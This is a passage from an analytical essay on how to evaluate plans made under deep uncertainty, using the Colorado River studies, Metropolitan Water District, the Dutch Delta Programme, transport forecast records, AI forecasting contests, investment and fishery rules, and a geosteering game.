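Governments seldom do even much simpler checks on finished projects. *Na het knippen van het lint* ("After Cutting the Ribbon"), a 2009 study by KiM, the Dutch institute for transport policy research, found that the transport ministry and other departments rarely evaluated completed projects unprompted. KiM gives four kinds of reasons. Policymakers are more interested in the future than the past. People who were optimistic about a project resist finding out they were wrong, partly because a bad evaluation can harm their careers. Project organizations often close as soon as the road opens, and staff leave, taking their knowledge with them. It is also hard to isolate a project's effects or to imagine the world without it.

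Evaluation is still possible. Van Dommele (2024) compared the cost-benefit analyses of five major Dutch highway projects with later evaluations. Such comparisons can show how accurate the original estimates were, but not what a rejected alternative would have achieved.

KiM's recommendations would not fill this gap. KiM suggests evaluating a limited number of projects about three years after they open, because after one year some effects haven't appeared and after five years other events have interfered. Three years may be enough for a motorway, but not for a plan that guards against a rare drought. KiM also prefers to evaluate individual projects rather than whole programmes, where the results of good and bad projects average out. But deep-uncertainty methods often produce a programme of linked actions, and evaluating each action separately would miss much of what the planners were trying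 to achieve.

KiM also advises evaluators to focus on learning rather than on whether the decision was correct, because officials who fear for their reputations will resist. It recommends a light form of evaluation for similar reasons, and notes that making evaluations compulsory in France did not guarantee success. A retrospective comparison of planning methods conflicts with both recommendations, because it requires access to old files, a model of a project that nobody built, and the cooperation of officials who may learn that they chose the wrong plan.

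## What happened to real plans made with these methods

Evaluators can follow a plan that a government adopted more easily than they can reconstruct one it rejected. They can compare what happened with what the analysts wrote down. This comparison seldom shows that the plan was better than the alternative, but it can expose faults in the analysis.

### Four questions

| Question | Records needed | What a "no" would suggest |
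|---|---|---|
| Did the future that occurred lie within the ensemble? | The analysts' ranges, and what was later observed | The ranges were too narrow, or the analysts left something out |
| Did trouble come under the stated failure conditions? | The written conditions, and the dates when the plan missed its goals | The analysts misjudged what the plan was sensitive to |
| Did the triggers fire in time and lead to action? | Monitoring data, trigger values and dates of decisions | The signposts were poor, or the people in charge didn't act |
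| Did the plan do better than its rival would have? | The rival's results | The planners chose the wrong plan for this future |

Anyone with the planners' file and ordinary public records can answer all of these questions except the last. River gauges show how much water came, and minutes show when a board acted. The last question depends on how the rival would have performed, which no record can show because it was never carried out. Even an evaluator who knew the rival's results would have evidence from only one future.

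The answerable questions also need careful interpretation. If analysts simulate river flows from very low to very high, the actual flow will fall within that range, so finding it there is much less informative than finding it outside. The failure conditions they identify are wrong if the plan fails without them or survives when they occur. A trigger can also fire on time without anyone acting on it.

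### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 compact and a 1944 treaty allot its users a total of 16.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year. Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream of it, Lake Mead, store water from wet years for dry ones. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, began the Basin Study, which looked at supply and demand over the next fifty years. They used robust decision making (RDM) to identify the conditions under which the existing way of managing the river would fail.

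The analysts simulated the Colorado River month by month from 2012 to 2060 in 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead more than 1,000 feet above sea level. They found this goal at risk when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow also averaged less than 13 million acre-feet a year during an eight-year drought.

The table shows the river's natural flow at Lees Ferry, just below Lake Powell. Natural flow is what would have passed if nobody upstream had stored or diverted water. The last figure comes from the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), and the others come from the Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty".

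| Period | Average natural flow (maf a year) |
|---|---|
| 1906–2024 | 14.6 |
| 1988–2024 | 13.0 |
| 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| 2012–2021, the driest ten years on record | 11.8 |

The driest decade on record began in the same year as the simulations, and its average flow was well below the 13 maf in the study's drought condition. According to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), Powell and Mead together held 12.5 maf in August 2026, the least since before Powell began to fill in 1963. The ensemble had included flows this low, and the reservoirs fell under the kind of conditions the analysts had identified.

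This is a modest success for the analysis. The analysts called this combination "Low Historical Supply" because it had already occurred on the river, so they were warning that a known danger could return. A forecast-based planner who expected a drier river would have given much the same warning. The condition on average flow also excludes very little, since even the average since 1906 is below 15 maf, so whether a period fits the description depends almost entirely on the drought condition.

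A record low doesn't count as a failure by the study's definition either, because that required Lake Mead to drop below 1,000 feet. The analysts tested the management in place in 2012, and governments have tightened it several times since. If Mead stays above 1,000 feet, the warning may have been too pessimistic, or people may have heeded it. An evaluator would need to know how low Mead would have gone under the old management to tell which.

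The verdict also depends on which goal the evaluator checks. The study's other main goal was for the upper states to send the lower ones at least 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year, averaged over any ten years. Releases from Lake Powell averaged 8.5 maf a year from 2008 to 2026. A long average can hide a bad decade, but the basin seems to have done reasonably well on this goal while its reservoirs emptied, partly because meeting the goal takes water out of Powell.

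The study also simulated four portfolios of measures, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation, that stakeholders had put together. The next measure in a portfolio began whenever one of three signposts (the level of either lake, or the flow over the previous five years) dropped below a threshold. In futures with declining supply, the two portfolios that best protected Lake Mead cost 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. The basin went ahead with options that carried little regret in any future rather than a whole portfolio, so we can't tell from the real river how well any of the four would have worked.

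A 2015 follow-up analysis estimated that, if the dry conditions of that time continued, managers would need to find another 2.1 million acre-feet (maf) a year by 2030, through new supplies or lower demand. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) sets cuts for the lower states of 1.25 maf in each of those two years and provides for them to save at least another 0.7 maf over the two years, for a total of about 1.6 maf a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2015 figure covers the whole basin and mostly consists of measures prepared years ahead, while the 2026 figure covers short-notice reductions in the lower states. But they are close enough to suggest that the analysts got the scale of the problem roughly right and that managers did too little about it beforehand.

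### The 2007 guidelines and their review

The 2007 Interim Guidelines were in force for most of this period. They predate the Basin Study and didn't come out of RDM, but they resemble an adaptive plan because they gave officials objective criteria for running the two reservoirs at low levels and required a later review of the guidelines themselves. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California's *Colorado River Management Report* (2021) quotes the review clause, which required the government to begin a formal review of the guidelines' effectiveness by the end of 2020. Reclamation published the finished review on 18 December 2020, so the calendar-based trigger worked thirteen years after officials wrote it.

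The Bureau of Reclamation judged the guidelines "largely effective" when measured against their stated purpose and the common themes of the 2007 decision, as its *Review of the 2007 Interim Guidelines & 7.D. Report* explains. According to the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, Reclamation credited them with benefits including more conservation, better planning for shortages, closer coordination of the two reservoirs, and a habit of negotiating before going to court. Reclamation also concluded from experience that stronger measures were needed to protect reservoir levels.

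A plan can meet its own aims and still do worse than another plan would have. Reclamation was also reviewing rules that it administers. One of the review's authors, quoted by the Water Education Foundation (2020), managed the agency's modelling and research group for the lower river. A reviewer with less at stake might have asked harder questions about the alternatives, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

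Before adopting the *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007), the Bureau of Reclamation compared forecasts of reservoir levels and river flows under each proposal and under a "No Action" alternative with no such guidelines. An ex post evaluation would simulate the adopted guidelines and the No Action alternative using the river flows that actually occurred.

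Comparing actual releases with the No Action alternative that Reclamation analysed in 2026 can't isolate the effect of the guidelines. That alternative is roughly the practice from before 2007, in which Lake Powell releases 8.23 maf in most years and the lower states lose at most 0.6 maf. Actual releases averaged 8.5 maf over 19 years, about 5 maf more in total than if Powell had released 8.23 maf every year. But the older practice also allowed larger releases to even out Lakes Powell and Mead, and the average doesn't show how often these would have occurred. Lake Mead also catches what Powell releases, so total storage depends on how much water people took out, and that depended on conservation deals that might never have existed without the guidelines. Estimating the guidelines' effect would require a model, and the modeller would have to decide which later agreements to leave in.

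With no rival plan to compare against, people judge the rules by the reservoir levels. In late 2020 the head of the Colorado River Board of California noted that the two lakes had stayed about half full since 2007 and called that "a pretty good marker" of success, according to The Water Desk's *Milestone Colorado River management plan mostly worked amid epic drought, review finds*. Less than six years later, with the lakes at record lows, the Department of the Interior wrote that the actions of the past two decades had "not been sufficiently robust". The rules he had praised were still the core of the system, and the main change was in the weather. But Reclamation had already called for stronger measures in 2020, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to.

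The record on triggers is clearer. Officials watched the reservoirs closely and acted repeatedly, but many of their actions were not in the original plan. They added drought measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Since 2021 they have also taken emergency steps to keep Lake Powell above 3,490 feet. Below that level, the dam cannot generate power, and water can leave only through outlets that may not be reliable under long use. In spring 2026, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, they cut the year's release from Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet (maf) to 6.0 maf and ordered the release of up to 1.0 maf of extra water from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream.

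The monitoring worked, and people responded to it, but the prepared responses were too small for the river conditions that followed, and each addition required new negotiations or an emergency decision. This is some evidence about how adaptive plans fail in practice, but little evidence about RDM, which was not used to set the 2007 criteria.

### The rules that began in October 2026

Reclamation did use deep-uncertainty methods for the successor rules, and it describes this as the first decision process in the basin to apply them across many kinds of resource. Modellers tested every alternative against 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. Average flow in these sequences ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, and over a quarter of the sequences are drier than 2000–2024.

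Analysts scored robustness as the share of futures in which an alternative met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month through 2060. They presented the scores as rankings, not as chances of success, which was sensible because the scores depend on the mix of futures. For example, Reclamation removed 996 very wet sequences from one source of 5,600 simulated sequences because it considered their high flows dubious and didn't want them to shift the whole set. Keeping them could have raised scores for avoiding shortage even if the rules being tested stayed the same.

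The failure conditions don't depend on that mix in the same way, and Reclamation stated some of them with unusual precision. The Supply Driven alternative ties releases from Powell to the river's flow over the previous three years. Analysts found it would probably let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 maf over any ten years. The driest decade on record averaged 11.8 maf, so a repeat of the recent past would meet that condition. The analysts set such thresholds so that about 90% of the futures they classed as safe were safe in the model. A threshold like this comes close to a commitment that an outsider could check later, although the 90% is a share of simulations and Reclamation doesn't offer it as a forecast.

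Nobody will be able to check that threshold, because the government didn't adopt Supply Driven. The seven states failed to agree on any long-term plan, even after the Interior Secretary convened their governors several times. In spring 2026, after publishing the draft analysis, Reclamation developed another option, and Interior adopted it in August. This option is a ten-year framework that sets principles and outer limits and leaves the operating rules to be written about every two years.

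The new framework settles much less in advance than an adaptive plan would. The first set of rules contains a few firm numbers, such as the 1.25 maf cut and a minimum level of 3,510 feet for Lake Powell, but some of its elevation triggers start a round of consultation. Interior defends this flexibility as leaving the states room to reach an agreement. With no agreement in sight, a rigid plan might not have lasted.

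The flexibility makes the framework harder to evaluate. To compare it with the other alternatives, modellers had to invent a representative set of rules, with releases from Powell between 5.0 and 12.0 maf and cuts of up to 3.6 maf. Any robustness score applies only to those assumed rules, and future Secretaries may write different ones. If Powell drops below its limit in 2031, critics and defenders of the framework could disagree over whether to blame the framework itself or the rules that officials chose within it.

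An outside reviewer checked the model behind the comparison. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Peer Review Report* summarizes his conclusion that nothing he found would invalidate the results, though several issues needed attention before the final version. His conclusion concerns whether the model's code represents the proposed rules properly, not whether its simulated futures resemble the real one.

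Reclamation published its description of the ensemble in January 2026, before the full extent of that winter's record-low snowpack was known. The simulations begin in January 2027, so an evaluator should be able to check then whether any of the three starting levels was as low as the real reservoirs. Other evidence will take years, because the new rules took effect only on 1 October 2026.

The process also provides some evidence on whether parties who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan, as advocates of these methods often argue. Reclamation held webinars and built a website where anyone could test strategies against thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and some of this work shaped the official alternatives. The states still didn't agree. They were dividing a shrinking supply, and understanding the possible futures better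 doesn't settle who should give up water. They might have disagreed even more without the analysis, but nobody can observe that either.

### Metropolitan Water District of Southern California

Metropolitan sells water wholesale to 26 local agencies that serve about 19 million people. It imports the water from the Colorado River and Northern California, and writes a new long-term plan about every five years. It has used deep-uncertainty methods since its 2010 plan, making it one of the longest-running users.

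Analysts tested the 2010 plan in more than 6,900 combinations of uncertain conditions. They identified where the plan failed and which factors were responsible, then derived signposts from those factors, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Adaptation Decision-Making at Metropolitan Water District of South California*. Metropolitan's progress report the following year described steps towards developing triggers and monitoring criteria, so the plan had signposts but still no finished set of triggers.

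RAND then stress-tested the 2015 plan in a study that it completed in early 2020 and never published in full. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes the design. Analysts created 4,848 futures by combining 101 climates, four projections of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of pumping regulations, and the success or failure of the California WaterFix, a large water project. They counted the plan as failing if shortages of more than 10,000 acre-feet had at least a 10% chance of occurring in a given year before 2035.

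With the WaterFix in place, the plan failed in 565 of 2,424 futures, or 23%. The table shows the conditions behind most of those failures.

| Growth in the region | The plan is at risk when |
|---|---|
| High | In any climate, unless rain increases in all the source regions |
| Metropolitan's base case, or growth at the urban edge | Local rainfall drops by more than 1.7% and temperature rises by more than 2.5°F by 2050, unless the other source regions become much wetter |
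| Balanced | Local rainfall drops by more than 22%, and rainfall in the northern source region by more than 11.9% |

The project's backers have since withdrawn their permit application, for political and scientific reasons. Half of RAND's futures had assumed that the WaterFix would not be built, so this ensemble covered a real surprise, which the one for the Turkish power plant did not. But the conditions in the table come from the half in which the WaterFix is built. RAND reports that the plan is far more vulnerable without it, so a manager who used these thresholds would now be warned too late. Another version of the project was in preparation, and the right thresholds depend on whether it succeeds.

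RAND's ensemble also didn't vary the rules for sharing the Colorado, although they were due to expire in 2026. California's proposed share of the 2027 cut is 440,000 acre-feet, and some of that could fall on Metropolitan. All four demand projections rose, although water use per person had been falling since 2008. If total demand fell instead, Metropolitan wouldn't run short, but it might spend heavily on supplies that nobody needed. RAND mentions this risk, but its measure of failure counted only shortages.

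RAND also proposed a way to monitor the conditions. Staff would draw a straight line through past rainfall and temperature in each region, extend it to 2055, and see whether it was heading for the thresholds. For rainfall this is unlikely to work. Suppose annual rainfall in a dry region typically varies by 40% around its average, and that one year's rain tells nothing about the next. The standard error of a trend estimated from $n$ years of data is then

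$$40\% \times \sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

per year. With 70 years of records that is about 0.24 percentage points, which adds up to 12 points over the next half-century. The threshold for the base case is a drop of 1.7%. A trigger that sits so far inside the noise would go off about as often by chance as for good reason. Temperature varies much less from year to year, so its trigger is more usable.

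The follow-up work on the Colorado found the same slowness. In one simulated future, the river's average flow fell towards 12 million acre-feet a year over several decades. A planner who initially put the chance of severe decline at 25%, and updated it correctly as the flows came in, was sure by 2040 that supply was declining but still couldn't tell whether the decline was severe. That may leave too little time to build large projects.

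Metropolitan still uses the approach. In June 2024 it was developing a climate plan with a framework for adaptive management (Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, *Climate Adaptation Master Plan for Water Task Force*, 2024), and in 2025 it was still refining the signposts (Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, *CAMP4W Working Memo 8*, 2025). The memo describes signposts as a way to understand trends and improve decisions, which is looser than setting triggers. Fifteen years of revision may simply be good monitoring, but until Metropolitan has triggers, an evaluator can't check whether they lead to action in time.

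RAND didn't compare the 2015 plan with any alternative strategy, even in simulation. Metropolitan found stress-testing useful enough to repeat, but that doesn't show that its customers have more reliable or cheaper water as a result.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

In 1953 a storm flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands and caused damage worth a tenth of the country's annual output. In response, the government built the Delta Works, a large system of dikes and barriers. By the 2000s the land was sinking, many dikes were overdue for maintenance, and the sea was expected to rise. The country created the Delta Programme, which runs until 2050, to deal with these problems.

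*Designing a century ahead* (Bloemen, Van Der Steen and Van Der Wal, 2018) explains the adaptive approach behind such planning. Raising dikes is a typical near-term measure, and the rate of sea-level rise is a typical signpost. Some triggers are scheduled, such as a review of flood protection standards every twelve years, while others depend on monitoring results.

They write that the effectiveness of the policy "remains to be seen", and instead examine whether the government has the knowledge, administration and political support to adapt. That is reasonable to study, but it is close to RAND's 1993 test of whether planners find a method useful. A stronger test is hard to get for flood protection because the Dutch could go decades without a serious flood under either a good plan or a mediocre one.

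Bloemen and colleagues also rate adaptive plans highest for problems that build up visibly. For sudden events such as tsunamis, they expect a fixed plan with plenty of margin to do better. The Dutch face both slow sea-level rise and storm surges that arrive in a day. Monitoring can help them decide when to raise a dike as the sea rises, but it is little help with storm surges.

By this standard, the Colorado should have been an easy case for an adaptive plan, because its reservoirs have been shrinking since 2000 and everyone involved could see the numbers. But governments couldn't agree on large enough cuts, which supports the emphasis that Bloemen and colleagues place on administration and politics. An episode from the Netherlands supports it too. In early 2007, before the Delta Programme existed, an attempt to secure 500 million euros for adaptation measures failed, while researchers and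 policymakers obtained 50 million for a research programme, on condition that the users of the research matched it. One episode proves little, but it makes sense that research is politically easier to fund than construction.

They argue for a political culture that treats a change of plan as a success, since an adaptive plan is supposed to change. That would help officials learn, but if every change counts as success, the plan can't fail. An evaluator could instead credit the plan only for changes that a written trigger set off, and not for those that followed a surprise. On the Colorado, the plan would get credit for the 2020 review but not for the emergency releases of 2026.

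### The cases side by side

A blank cell means that evidence is missing or that it is too early to tell.

| Case | Future within the ensemble? | Trouble under the stated conditions? | Triggers fired in time and led to action? | Better than its rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Basin Study, 2012 | Yes, for river flow | Mostly: record-low reservoirs followed the kind of drought it named | | |
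| Colorado guidelines, 2007 (adaptive, but not from RDM) | | | Partly: the review came on time, but the prepared measures were too small | |
| Colorado framework, 2026 | | | | |
| Metropolitan's 2010 plan | | | Triggers still in development a year later | |
| Metropolitan's 2015 plan, tested in 2020 | Partly: it covered the loss of the WaterFix but not new rules for the Colorado | | | |
| Delta Programme | | | | |

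These six rows provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Three concern one river, and two concern an agency that draws water from it, so a single drought affects five of them.

They also aren't a random sample of plans made with these methods. Reclamation funded RAND's collection of case studies, which includes Metropolitan, to raise awareness of the methods among water planners. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning*, a separate collection, also features Metropolitan and Reclamation's Colorado study. People who want to promote a method have little reason to write up an agency that tried it once and went back to forecasting, or a report that no board ever read. The published record therefore overrepresents agencies that liked the methods.

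Published cases could make the methods look either better or worse than they are. Agencies tend to turn to these methods when they are already in difficulty, as the Colorado River states were in 2010, and a plan for a river in decline may turn out badly even if the planners chose well. Counting the successes and failures in published cases would therefore not show how often the methods succeed. Measuring that would require a list of every agency that commissioned such an analysis, including those that never published it, and a comparison with similar agencies that planned in some other way.

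## Evidence from large samples: forecast errors and repeated decisions

Forecasting has a longer record than robust planning because anyone can compare a traffic forecast with a later count. If such forecasts are usually badly wrong, planning around them looks unwise. In a few other fields, such as investing and drilling, people make the same kind of choice so often that researchers can score the choices as well as the forecasts.

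### The record of transport forecasts

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecasts with first-year traffic at 210 road and rail projects around the world. *The 'Dark Side' Of Transit Forecasting* (Steins, 2005) reports that about half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, with no serious bias in either direction. Forecasts of transit ridership were 106% too high on average. With an error of that size, a line planned for 100,000 passengers a day would carry about 49,000. The researchers blamed manipulation by special interests and saw no improvement over time.

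Forecasts look more accurate in newer and larger samples. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) describes a comparison of 1,291 road projects, about nine in ten of which opened in 2003 or later. Actual traffic differed from the forecast by about 17% on average, compared with about 28% in the 1990s. Traffic was about 6% below forecast on average, but it would have been 1% above after an adjustment for high unemployment between 2008 and 2014. One recession therefore accounts for most of the apparent bias in more than a thousand projects, so the effective sample size is again smaller than the number of projects. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (2024) reports that accuracy has also improved over time across 164 large American transit projects.

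The size of a forecast error also depends on what the planner wanted to know. *Improving Transport Demand Forecasting* compares a 2015 forecast for a metro line in Rotterdam with later ticket data. After a correction for the pandemic, eight of the ten stations had 9 to 40% fewer passengers than forecast, which matters to someone designing stations. But people travelled further than expected, so total passenger kilometres, which matter to someone deciding how many trains to run, were 18% above the forecast.

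The good record on roads and the bad record on transit provide little evidence about reservoir planning. Most of these comparisons use traffic soon after opening, and shorter-range forecasts tend to be more accurate, so the comparisons are a poor guide to forecasts for 2060. If promoters inflated the transit forecasts on purpose, changing the planning method might not help, because a promoter could also choose a favourable ensemble of futures.

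### When a wrong forecast leads to a wrong choice

McCahill reports that 95% of the road forecasts were "accurate to within half a lane". This measure is closer to what a planner needs than a percentage, because roads are built in whole lanes. But a forecast this accurate can still lead to the wrong number of lanes. Suppose engineers calculate how many lanes the traffic needs and round up. If they forecast a need for 2.3 lanes, they build three, which is right if the true need is 2.7 but one too many if it is 1.9. When needs are spread evenly between whole numbers, an error of 0.2 lanes changes the number built one time in five, and an error of half a lane changes it half the time.

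A large forecast error can also be harmless. In the reservoir example, the forecast-based planner expects the middle future and builds at once. If the severe future comes instead, the forecast was badly wrong, but building at once is still the best plan, so its regret is zero. If the mild future comes, the regret is 240 million. If the three futures were equally likely, a perfect forecast would save this planner 80 million on average, all of it in the mild future, so spending more to distinguish the middle future from the severe one would gain nothing.

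Planners also revise their forecasts. A utility that updates its forecast every five years and starts building only when the latest one shows a shortage behaves much like a utility with an adaptive plan. Judging the utility by the errors in its first forecast would exaggerate how badly it planned.

In *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals*, Parra López (2026) argues that evaluators should compare a project's expected and actual profitability, since this combines errors in cost, timing and traffic. He measures profitability by the economic rate of return, the annual return to society as a whole. If the required return is 12%, a project whose return falls from 25% to 14% was still worth building despite losing 44% of its expected return, while a project whose return falls from 13% to 11% was not worth building, even though it lost only 15%.

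Parra López collected transport projects financed by the World Bank and two regional development banks, using completion reports from 2000 to 2024. Forecasts of returns were mostly unbiased, and relatively few projects fell below the required rate of return. Results in the national reviews he cites look much worse. In France, 10 of 13 projects earned less than expected and five had negative returns. According to a Spanish review, most of the country's high-speed rail corridors were socially unprofitable. Parra López suggests that the banks do better because they appraise projects that others sponsor and must publish a later evaluation. If so, planners' incentives are a bigger problem than their ability to forecast.

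That explanation is plausible, but the banks wrote the completion reports themselves, about a year after construction ended. Most of the traffic used to calculate each "actual" return had not yet occurred, so the comparison is partly between an old forecast and a newer one.

A rate of return also compares a project only with not building it, so a good return doesn't rule out a better alternative. That comparison depends on an estimate of how much traffic there would have been without the project, and evaluators rarely check this estimate. Researchers could check it for 35 road projects in Denmark and the United Kingdom because the projects were still unbuilt in the year the forecast was for. Such delays are one of the few ways to observe the alternative that planners rejected.

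### AI forecasters

Forecasting may be improving quickly. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had predicted things such as the price of oil and new limits on data centres. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his system and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data.

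The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and results have been closer against stronger opponents. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's own summer comparison, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system.

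The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But its human predictions date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

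The main limitation of this evidence for long-term planning is its short time horizon. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that researchers concentrate on short-term questions because they don't want to wait fifty years for a result. An ideal test would ask an AI system with no knowledge of recent decades to forecast them.

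A planner also needs to know what would happen under each plan, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Utilities may build dams because they already expect droughts, so the answer to "if the utility builds, will there be shortages?" could be yes even though dams prevent shortages. The institute is using a computer strategy game to study the difference between what tends to follow a decision and what the decision causes. A utility can't go back and try another decision, but researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

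Better short-term forecasts would help both adaptive and forecast-based planners. A utility could use them to predict whether demand will reach its trigger next year. But a dam takes many years to build, so the utility would still have to commit to building one well before a four-month forecast could help.

People and machines can also make poor decisions from good forecasts. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches. It reports that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agents went against the outcome that their reasoning most supported. That isn't always a mistake, since a bet on an unlikely result can be worthwhile at long odds. The evidence is limited because all the agents bet on the same 103 matches and the results come from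 a press release. Still, the test separates the quality of a forecast from that of the decision based on it, which few evaluations of real plans do.

### Equal weights and harvest rules

Investors face a version of the choice between forecast-based and robust planning. They can estimate each asset's return and risk and calculate the best portfolio, or they can put the same amount in every asset, which requires no forecast. The results are unusually easy to compare because anyone can calculate from public prices what the rejected portfolio would have earned, and a small investor's choice doesn't affect those prices.

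Suppose two funds have true average returns of 8% and 6% a year above the rate on a safe deposit. Both have a standard deviation of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Funds are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation.

| Portfolio | Average return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible: 71% in the better fund | 7.4% | 17.8% | 0.416 |
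| Equal weights | 7.0% | 17.3% | 0.404 |
| Everything in the better fund | 8.0% | 20.0% | 0.400 |
| Everything in the worse fund | 6.0% | 20.0% | 0.300 |

Equal weights lose very little even to an investor who knows the true returns, and real investors have to estimate them. After ten years, the standard error of the difference between the funds' average returns is

$$\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 6.3\%$$

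a year, compared with a true difference of 2%. If the returns are normally distributed, the worse fund will have the better ten-year record 38% of the time. An optimizer who is cautious about such records will do better than one who simply picks the past winner, but the most that optimizing can add to the Sharpe ratio here is 0.012. Small estimation errors can easily cost more than that.

Even if both portfolios' returns were recorded, the best portfolio's advantage in average return would take about 400 years to reach two standard errors. Checking prices every month instead of every year wouldn't help, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the record covers. Evidence accumulates faster across many markets, provided they don't all rise and fall together.

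The result also depends on the gap between the funds' true returns. If these were 12% and 2%, equal weights would be a much poorer choice, and ten years of data would usually identify the better fund. Simple rules do well when the options are similar and the data are noisy. Some planners also can't spread money evenly, because a project such as a dam is useless if only half of it is built.

Fishery managers also make the same decision repeatedly when they set catch limits. Some use a harvest rule, a formula that converts survey results and catch records into the next limit. Scientists first test candidate rules on simulated fish stocks, much as RDM analysts test plans in an ensemble of futures. After managers adopt a rule, scientists check whether new observations fall within the range the simulations covered. Under the exceptional circumstances provisions for southern bluefin tuna, managers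 can reconsider the rule if events fall outside what the scientists tested.

This procedure addresses the complaint that advocates can always redraw the failure conditions afterwards, as long as the managers define "exceptional" beforehand. The definition has to allow for unusual readings that occur by chance. Suppose scientists check four independent indicators every year, each against a range that should contain it 95% of the time. Even if the simulations are right, the chance that at least one indicator falls outside its range is 19% in any year and 87% over a decade. A single unusual reading is therefore weak evidence against the rule. A fish stock that stays healthy also doesn't show that the chosen rule did better than the rejected ones, because those were only simulated.

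### Steering a well

*An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020) describes a game about drilling for oil that was used to score people's decisions over several rounds. The player steers a well through layers of rock, trying to stay near the top of a layer of sand. The sand's position is uncertain, and the game represents this uncertainty with 120 possible versions of the geology. As the well advances, simulated measurements around the drill bit update all 120. Players make up to 14 decisions in a round, each to change direction or stop.

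An algorithm played against geoscientists at a workshop in Norway in 2019. For each possible next step $y$, it found the best way to continue in each version of the geology, then chose the step with the highest average value:

$$\max_y \; \frac{1}{120}\sum_{j=1}^{120}\left[O_j(y) + 0.9\,V_j(y)\right]$$

$O_j(y)$ is the value of the next segment in version $j$, and $V_j(y)$ is the value of the best continuation. The factor of 0.9 gives later segments less weight. The method maximizes an average, so it is closer to forecast-based planning with a probability distribution than to RDM, although Alyaev and colleagues call it robust optimization.

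The algorithm beat 28 of the 29 people who qualified. The researchers scored each well as a percentage of the best possible well for the true geology, which is a way of expressing regret. They had created the geology, so a computer search could find a close approximation to that best well. The one person who finished ahead did so because of a 92% score in the first round. Nobody beat the algorithm in more than one of the three rounds.

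Three rounds are too few to show reliably which strategy is better. If the better of two strategies has a 70% chance of winning any one round, the worse one will still win a three-round match 22% of the time, and it would take 25 rounds to reduce that to about 2%. The algorithm's score also comes from only two different geologies, because the second and third rounds used the same one to check whether players were consistent, and the algorithm always makes the same decisions from the same data.

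People were also at a disadvantage, because the algorithm could evaluate up to 100,000 possibilities for each decision, while the geoscientists had about six minutes for an entire round. Some said in interviews that they had taken more risks than they would on a real well because it was a competition. But the researchers excluded players who never reached the sand, which made the people look better as a group.

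The game's biggest limitation as evidence about deep uncertainty is the same as the lake retest's. The true geology came from the same distribution as the 120 versions, so the algorithm had the right set of possibilities from the start. The game is good evidence that an algorithm can average over known possibilities better than a hurried expert can. A game whose true geology had a fault or an extra layer that none of the 120 versions contained would be a closer test of robustness.

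### Scoring projections when no scenario comes true

RDM analysts describe what would happen if certain conditions held, and epidemiologists have had to work out how to score such statements. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths over three to twelve months under scenarios that never matched events exactly. Each round usually had four scenarios, combining two assumptions about one uncertainty with two about another, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

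Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the assumptions and the models separately. Reality fell between the low and high assumptions for 14 of the 19 pairs they could evaluate. But in 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the hub hadn't anticipated in its scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub had to abandon another round before publication because Omicron appeared.

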